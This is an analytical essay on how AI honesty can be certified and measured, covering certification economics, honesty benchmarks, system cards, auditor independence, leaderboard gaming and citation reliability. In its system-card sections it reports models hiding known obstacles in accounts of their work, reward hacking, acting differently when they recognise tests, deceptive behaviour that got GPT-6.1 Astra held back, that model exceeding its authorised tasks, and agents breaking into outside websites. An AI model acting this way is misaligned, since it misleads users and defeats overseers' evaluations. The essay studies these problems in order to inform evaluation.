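The accuracy label was simple, and participants had passed a comprehension test before they started. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, models a market in which some users can't understand a certificate. Two firms each choose between a more reliable AI model and a less reliable one. The more reliable model is slower and costs more to supply. A firm that offers it can buy a certificate, which is always truthful. Both firms then set their prices. Users also prefer one firm or the other for unrelated reasons, such as a familiar interface.

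A share λ of users understand the certificate and value the extra reliability at *v*. The rest give the reliable model no credit for it when they choose, although they benefit from it if they happen to buy it. Everyone notices the slower speed, which makes the model worth ℓ less to them. On average, users therefore see the reliable model as worth λ*v* − ℓ more than the other. Let *c* be its extra cost per user, and let *t* measure how strongly users prefer one firm for unrelated reasons. If only one firm offers the reliable model, its profit is

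(3*t* + λ*v* − ℓ − *c*)² ÷ 18*t*,

before any fixed costs and the price of the certificate. If neither firm offers it, each earns *t*/2.

Suppose *t* = 1, *v* = 1.5, ℓ = 0.2 and *c* = 0.3, with no fixed or certification costs. The reliable model then creates 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1 more in value per user than the other model, so it should be available for sale.

| Share who understand the certificate (λ) | Reliable firm's profit | Other firm's profit | Reliable firm's share of users |
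|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 47% |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 62% |

If both firms offer the less reliable model, each earns 0.50. When λ is 0.2, a firm that switches to the reliable model earns only 0.44, so neither switches. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of outcome a quality trap. When λ is 0.8, the first firm to switch earns 0.76 and its rival earns 0.29, so the rival does better to switch too. Competition then removes the first firm's extra profit, and each firm earns 0.50 again, but users now get the reliable model from both.

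The break-even value of λ is one third, because λ*v* has to exceed ℓ + *c*. Fixed costs raise this value. Even at λ = 0.8, the first firm to switch gains only 0.26, so it will not switch if research and certification together cost more than that.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their model differs from Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument, in which buyers assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. In their model, users who can't read a certificate don't notice when one is missing, so they don't penalize a firm for lacking one. The assumption that these users give reliability no weight at all is strong. Someone who would never open an evaluation report might still see a headline about it, or use whatever model her employer has chosen.

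The model suggests that a certificate should be easy to read, even if it leaves out some detail. A more thorough certificate that fewer people understand could lower λ below the break-even point. Erlei and colleagues' results support this to some extent. In the market with three lemons, people who saw only the accuracy label earned about as much on average as people with full disclosure did in the market with nine.

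### What the tests measure

Factual accuracy is the easiest property to measure among those grouped under honesty, though strictly speaking it is a different property. SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues used, counts only right answers, so an honest model that knew very little would score poorly.

AA-Omniscience also measures whether a model admits that it doesn't know. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 but had the highest accuracy.

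| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

A student preparing for a pub quiz would do better with Claude, and a pharmacist would do much better with Gemini. A certificate labelled only "truthful" would hide this difference, which is an argument for publishing the underlying numbers as well.

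Developers could raise their scores on a public test by training on its questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private and compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The average difference was only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that memorised answers have inflated the scores.

The scores have improved a great deal since the test launched in November 2025. At launch, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate among leading models, at 28 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times as high. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4 per cent. The questions had changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and Google may have had other reasons to reduce hallucinations. Still, the improvement is what we would expect if developers compete on honesty once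 buyers can measure it.

The hallucination rate can mislead when it appears alone, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions. The net score guards against this, because a model that declined every question would also score zero there, but zero is not a perfect net score.

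A factual quiz is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it summarises a contract or reports on its own work. Artificial Analysis also runs a test that is closer to real use, based on 120 private legal tasks from the company Harvey. The test compares each piece of work with the source documents and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, however good the rest is.

None of these tests distinguishes a lie from a mistake. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, tries to do so by asking a model the same question in two ways. A neutral version is meant to reveal what the model believes, and the other version pressures it to say something different. If the model contradicts its neutral answer under pressure, MASK counts that as a lie. This comes much closer to measuring honesty, but it works only if the neutral answer is what the model believes.

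Developers test for deception too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users, "blocker deception" and a broken search tool. The last section presumably covers whether a model reports that its search failed or makes up results.

The startup Gray Swan publishes figures on a related fault, reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get high marks without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that cheats and presents the result as finished work has misled its user, although cheating on a task is not the same as lying.

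A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but in OpenAI's own tests it was more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. A developer with mixed results can choose which ones to advertise.

### System cards and the model OpenAI held back

The finding about obstacles comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026. A system card is a report on a model's capabilities and risks that a developer publishes when it releases the model. System cards are the closest thing in AI to the voluntary disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom described.

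*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings OpenAI published. The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI chose to publish these unflattering results, as the unravelling argument predicts.

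Few buyers will read them, however. The launch page, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, starts with professional work and lower costs, and covers safety and alignment only just before the prices. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, λ is probably small for a system card. OpenAI also chose the tests and ran them itself.

A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them than it does with users, so a certifier could examine the exact model that goes on sale and still get the wrong result. This affects tests of lying much more than factual quizzes, because knowing that a quiz is a quiz doesn't supply the answers. thezvi expects test recognition to make evaluations more misleading over time.

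Two months before the GPT-6.2 release, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

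Users would have had great difficulty discovering this themselves. If a model gives a false account of how a long task went, the user has to go through the records or redo the work to find out, and people delegate tasks to avoid that work. It was less clear with ordinary hallucinations that developers know how honest their models are. Here OpenAI did know, and its users would not have, which is the situation Akerlof described.

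A developer that privately knows of a defect doesn't always sell the product anyway. OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and explained why, though it had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* recounts that the company had recently admitted its agents had broken into several outside websites and services, and that it was publicly calling for slower AI development. OpenAI also didn't lose everything it had invested, because it kept the underlying base model for later versions of GPT-6 and planned to find the cause of the problem and train for better behaviour.

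OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra worked like a certificate that the company issues to itself. Every model it releases has met its standard, but users don't know how much deception that standard allows or how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to the limit. Another developer with a lower standard could have released a model just like GPT-6.1 Astra, and its customers would have had no way to tell that the standard was lower.

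## Keeping the evaluators independent

An outside evaluator could hold every developer to the same standard, but users would then have to judge the evaluator. They can't see how carefully it tested a model or which results it left out, so there is still an information asymmetry, now between users and the evaluator. Outside evaluation still helps if evaluators are easier to trust than developers. They have no model to sell, and users need to judge only a few of them. But evaluators often get their income from the companies they assess.

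### When the seller picks the rater

Before the financial crisis of 2008, companies that issued debt usually chose and paid the agencies that rated it. A strict agency risked losing their business to a lenient one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of this effect. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are bundles of debt resold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the CDOs more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the problem was not just a lack of skill. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more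 business at stake.

In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay for ratings up front. An agency then keeps its fee even if the issuer dislikes the result, but the issuer still decides whom to hire next time.

Choosing among evaluators can mislead buyers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would each score a model correctly on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. If a developer hires all five and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 6 points too high on average.

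### A certifier that reveals very little

A certifier can also leave buyers poorly informed without lying or making mistakes. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose one certifier can see the honesty scores, from 10 to 100, of the ten developers in the unravelling example. Suppose also that users draw the right conclusion about any developer without a certificate. The certifier chooses what to disclose on its certificate and charges as much as developers will pay.

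| What the certificate reveals | Fee | Developers that buy it | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| A score of at least 60 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| A score of at least 10 | 45 | 10 | 450 |

Every model meets the last standard, so users learn nothing from the certificate and value a certified model at the average, 55. They would assume that an uncertified model was the worst, worth 10. Each developer will therefore pay up to 45 for a certificate. At that price it keeps 10 whatever its model's score, so it would gain nothing by raising the score from 50 to 100.

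This result depends on users assuming the worst about an uncertified model. If they assumed it was average, nobody would pay for a certificate that every model can get. The extreme result is unlikely because many AI users probably wouldn't notice a missing certificate. But a certifier would still have reason to set a standard that many of its paying customers can meet.

Certification can improve quality even on these terms. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) model a seller that chooses the quality of its product, and find that the presence of a certifier gives the seller more reason to make a good one. Quality is still lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

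A certifier that reports only pass or fail may still be serving the public. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) cites work by Harbaugh and Rasmusen showing that coarse grades can inform the public better because they draw middling sellers into voluntary certification. Where the certifier sets the pass mark matters more. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) expect pass-or-fail tests to dominate when sellers choose what buyers learn, and find that a public authority could improve matters by raising the standard.

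Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Relying on that is risky, because competition among credit rating agencies let issuers choose their raters. Competition is more likely to help if buyers choose the certifier, or if sellers can't hide a result they dislike.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a different remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant hires and pays. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees on average, and plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the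 most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. The visits were unannounced and usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit.
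- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

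The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 28 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

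The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants would still hire them. Higher pay alone would probably have failed too. For an auditor who had been inventing readings, taking real ones would have cost about 26,000 rupees more, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old average.

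In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price.

### Applying the lesson to AI

In a similar system for AI, developers would pay fixed fees into a common pool. A lottery would choose each model's evaluator, and a second evaluator would repeat some of the tests. These back-checks should be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution could change between visits, because the second evaluator can put the same questions to the same model.

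The lottery would be harder to arrange for AI, because it needs several evaluators capable of testing a leading model. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year. Its plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them in the year before the study. An honest report on an AI model will change its developer's behaviour only if a regulator or enough customers act on it.

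Mittal proposes a way to keep evaluators honest without a regulator. The evaluator publishes a signed record of each test in a permanent public log, so that anyone can repeat the test and expose a false result. It can also post a bond, which a harmed customer receives if a repeat test shows the evaluator inflated a score. Customers also compare ratings with their own experience and give less weight to evaluators that are regularly too generous.

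Mittal concedes that a developer and an evaluator could still profit from collusion for a while. A public log would expose invented results but not a biased choice of tests. If a test is expensive to repeat, customers must again trust the evaluator's word. Mittal's last safeguard also fails for credence goods, whose buyers most need an evaluator but often never learn how well the work was done.

If an evaluator keeps its test questions secret to stop developers training on them, outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether the questions are fair. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide any part of their process. The term covers both companies that write their own tests, such as Scale AI, and leaderboards based on public votes. If a second evaluator could see the questions, it could recheck the first one's work without revealing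 the test to developers.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, became the best-known leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. The score measures what people prefer rather than honesty, but an honesty leaderboard would face the same difficulties.

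*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

If a developer submits several versions and keeps the highest score, some of its lead will be due to luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

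The operators, now called Arena, replied that their rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. They also disputed the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated advantage of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of comparisons, while one with an 11-point lead wins just under 52 per cent.

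Arena is right that the simulated gains rest on an assumption. Its answer about the identical copies is weaker. Their scores differed by no more than chance would explain, as Arena said, but a developer that publishes its best result benefits from chance. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent margins, picking the best of 27 identical models would raise the published score by about 20 points on average until new votes corrected it.

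Singh and colleagues called for Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena promised a smaller change. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes correct for a score that was high by luck, but users still don't learn how the unreleased versions did.

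Neither side is entirely disinterested. Several people who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and they sent Arena their recommendations before publishing.

The Llama 4 launch exposed another problem, which is that a developer can submit one version of a model for evaluation and release a different one. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's operators, who said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick on their site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They promised to add the public version. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), as updated that September, limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

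### Whether users get the model that was tested

Even if evaluators test the right model fairly, users may receive answers from a different one. Many businesses use models through an API, which lets their software send questions to a provider's computers. The provider may be the model's developer or a company that hosts other developers' models.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe why a provider might secretly substitute another model. A smaller model, or a compressed copy of the one requested, costs less to run. The provider may also be short of capacity and send some questions to a less busy model.

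Cai and colleagues found that simple checks rarely detect when a provider substitutes a cheaper model. They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed copy, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking the model what it is reveals at most its family and maker, and the provider can instruct it to give a false name. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, which would let it pass published benchmarks while customers got the cheaper model.

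*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive check that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that model would be to write each answer. Honest providers use different settings, some of which make the wording more random, but these tend to shift the likelihood of all the answers together. The check adjusts for that common shift, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. It raises an alarm if there are more of them than an honest provider's settings would explain.

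The researchers tested the check on 26 services they had classed as honest, and it wrongly flagged each one in at most 7 per cent of audits. They also built mixtures in which a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers. With 200 questions, which cost less than 16 cents, the check detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting it never detected the substitution, and it seldom did even when the substitute's share rose to a quarter of the answers.

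An auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to use this method. Copies of open-weight models are easy to get, but the developers of the most popular chatbots don't release their models. A certifier could solve this by keeping a copy of each model it tests, if developers allowed it. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which model produced an answer, but providers would have to choose to install it.

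Some forms of cheating can be prevented without an auditor by removing the provider's incentive to cheat. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from billing. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and users can't see how the model divided its text. A provider could report "Damascus" as four tokens when the model had produced two, and charge double. Charging by the character would remove the incentive, because anyone can count characters. Honesty has no unit that users can count, so a developer can't charge for it in a way they can check on the bill.

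Even when users do get the model that was tested, its ability to recognise tests can still make the results misleading.

### Pledges and laws in late 2026

After several incidents in the summer of 2026, developers promised outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

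Later that September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor. No court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

An embedded evaluator can see much more than one that only sends questions through an API. It could check that the model on sale is the one it tested, and it might learn which tests the developer ran and didn't publish. But working closely with a developer could make it less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat results are more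 encouraging, since the same audit firms became more truthful once the plants no longer chose or paid them. The pledges will be worth more if developers likewise give up control over who evaluates them and what the evaluators may publish.

These arrangements are also mainly a response to severe risks. The accord's official subject is "super intelligence", and government testing has a similar emphasis. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested that model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before its release. Such a test can be very important, but it doesn't measure whether the model will explain a tenant's lease correctly. An evaluator with that kind of access could add tests of everyday honesty at little extra cost, but someone would have to ask for them.

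## Citations and provenance

A citation can help a user check the specific answer she is about to use, while a test score, even from an independent evaluator, only measures how often a model is right on average. If a chatbot tells a tenant that her landlord must give two months' notice and links to the relevant law, she can read the clause herself instead of trusting the developer or an evaluator.

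A good citation lowers the verification cost. In the earlier example, a three-minute check was worthwhile only if a wrong answer would cost the user more than 25 dollars. If a link to the right paragraph shortens the check to 30 seconds, the threshold falls to about 4 dollars. But the link helps only if somebody opens it and the source says what the answer claims (citation support).

### How to check a cited answer

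Suppose a chatbot writes that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure tablets, so people who take these tablets should use paracetamol instead. A link follows the sentence. A thorough check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. This sentence makes three, about blood pressure, about the tablets and about paracetamol.
2. Find the source of each claim. The link may be meant for all three or only for the last.
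3. Confirm that the source exists.
4. Confirm that it supports the claim. A page about ibuprofen and stomach ulcers would be real and close to the topic, but no help.
5. Judge whether the source is reliable. A health service's page deserves more trust than one from a shop that sells paracetamol.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, observes that a list of sources often shows only whether the sources exist, and sometimes not even that reliably. A reader needs to know which source goes with which claim to judge whether the claim is supported. She also needs details such as a study's design, age and patient population to judge its reliability.

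Software can help with most of these steps. The medical system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits an answer into single facts and checks each against source documents. Matching claims to links is hard because a link at the end of a paragraph may cover one sentence or several, so a program needs a rule for deciding which sentences it covers.

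### Links to pages that never existed

A program can test in a few seconds whether a link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links given by models and by research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. Most of these systems were from 2025. When a page failed to load, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they concluded that the page had probably never existed and classed the link as hallucinated.

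The models each hallucinated between 3 and 13 per cent of their links. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real, although Rao and colleagues think their figures are too low overall. The two research agents together invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for eight models with ordinary search. That difference comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 per cent, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

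Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program for testing links, so that they could correct their citations before answering.

| Model | Dead links without the program | Dead links with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The program could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of the links, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visits. In a sample of these links, most were working pages. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less because it kept returning links that the program had already rejected.

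A developer can therefore get rid of most dead links with little effort. This helps users, but it also removes a sign that something is wrong with the answer. Once every link works, users have to read the sources to find the remaining errors.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. An AI model made the last two judgments. These are the results for six of the models.

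| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A user who only opened the links and glanced at the pages would think all six models cited well. GPT-5.4 had less support for its claims than the older GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 had less than the older Claude Opus 4.5.

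More searching made the models' citations less reliable. The cited pages supported 79 per cent of GPT-5.4's cited claims when it could make only two tool calls (searches or similar actions), but 17 per cent when it could make up to 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. On this evidence, each link in a long report with a hundred links deserves less trust than each link in a short report with five, even though the long report may look more thorough.

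These percentages probably make the models look worse than they are. The test counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain, and it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. A model's own remark could therefore count as a failed citation. An unsupported claim may also be true and have a better source elsewhere.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer biomedical research questions, found a much lower error rate but the same pattern. About 35 of 4,863 citations, or 0.7 per cent, were invented. Of the real ones it assessed, 15.9 per cent pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. One model, GLM-5.1, invented about 15 per cent of its citations, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it supplied from memory.

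SourceCheckup, an earlier medical study by Kevin Wu and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025), measured these errors by statement and by answer. They asked seven models 800 medical questions and used software to compare about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, sources failed to support about 30 per cent of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If the errors had been spread at random, about 83 per cent of answers with five statements would have contained one. The errors evidently cluster, so a user who finds one bad citation has good reason to distrust the others in the same answer.

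SourceCheckup's automatic judge agreed with a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to show that a large share of citations fail, but it would be a problem if citations were good. Suppose that only 5 per cent of citations lack support and the judge is wrong 12 per cent of the time in both directions. It will then flag

0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12 ≈ 0.16,

or 16 per cent of all citations, and almost three quarters of those flags will be false alarms. A developer that showed the flags to users would make its model look three times as careless as it was. The better citations become, the more accurate the judge has to be.

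### What news organisations found

Journalists are well placed to check answers about the news because they know what their own organisations published. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results.

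The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 per cent of the queries. Perplexity did best, with 37 per cent wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94 per cent. ChatGPT named the wrong article in 134 of its 200 answers, but only 15 answers expressed doubt. Deals between AI companies and publishers didn't guarantee accuracy. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts.

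Few people use a chatbot to find the source of an excerpt, and some of the publishers blocked the tools from reading their sites. The researchers also ran each query only once. So the test is better evidence that the tools guessed when they should have declined to answer than it is of how often everyday answers contain bad links.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC used more realistic questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions about the news, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025).

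They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31 per cent of answers. These included claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source at all. Gemini accounts for much of the 31 per cent, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent for both Copilot and Perplexity.

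The questions included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which gave the assistants more opportunities to credit it wrongly. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. But they also reported that the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the first and second rounds of the BBC's own tests.

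Some mistakes in the EBU study came from unreliable sources, and a test of links would miss them. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as fact. A model can also rely on weak sources without making an obvious mistake. In Rao and colleagues' tests, 18 per cent of GPT-5.1's links went to the discussion site Reddit. A Reddit thread may be a good source for fixing a particular dishwasher but a poor one for a drug dose, so a fixed list of approved sites would not solve the problem.

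Later checks of news answers were no more reassuring. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish repeat of the EBU study, presented in January 2026, had similar results. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots for the top five news stories in Quebec, with a link to each. Of the 839 links they gave him, 311 led to an article, and 142, or about one in six of the total, led to an article that fully matched the chatbot's summary.

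In the spring and early summer of 2026, Onweller and colleagues' tests and *OpenBioRQ* found that invented sources had become rare in most of the systems tested, but unsupported claims were still common.

### Whether users open the links

In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 adults in the United States. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1 per cent of visits and an ordinary search result on 8 per cent. When the page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15 per cent of visits. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others. Many people also had no need to check the summary, for example if they only wanted to know how to spell a word.

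Surveys give higher figures. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 4 per cent of people in 27 markets always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The 4 per cent includes respondents who never use chatbots for news, so the share among users must be higher. Survey figures can exceed click rates because a person who opens only one link in fifty can still truthfully say that she clicks on links.

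Citations affect trust even when people don't open them. In an experiment that Yifan Ding and colleagues published in 2025, participants asked questions and received a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

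Search Arena, a 2025 project by Mihran Miroyan and colleagues, found a similar effect on users' choices. Users compared answers from two AI models with web search and voted for the better one. In about 12,000 votes, they tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. A developer that trains on such votes will teach its model to add links whether or not they support its claims.

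People also judge an AI answer by the source it names. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), Reeves describes a survey on how much cited publishers make AI answers seem plausible. A chatbot that cites the BBC gains some credibility from the BBC's reputation, and the chatbot's errors can damage that reputation. The EBU report cites a survey in which 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

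### When a citation is a false signal

A citation is a useful signal of quality only if it is harder for a careless model to provide than for a careful one. A model can add a link with almost no effort, but finding a page that supports the claim takes more work, and a user can't tell whether the model found one unless she opens the link.

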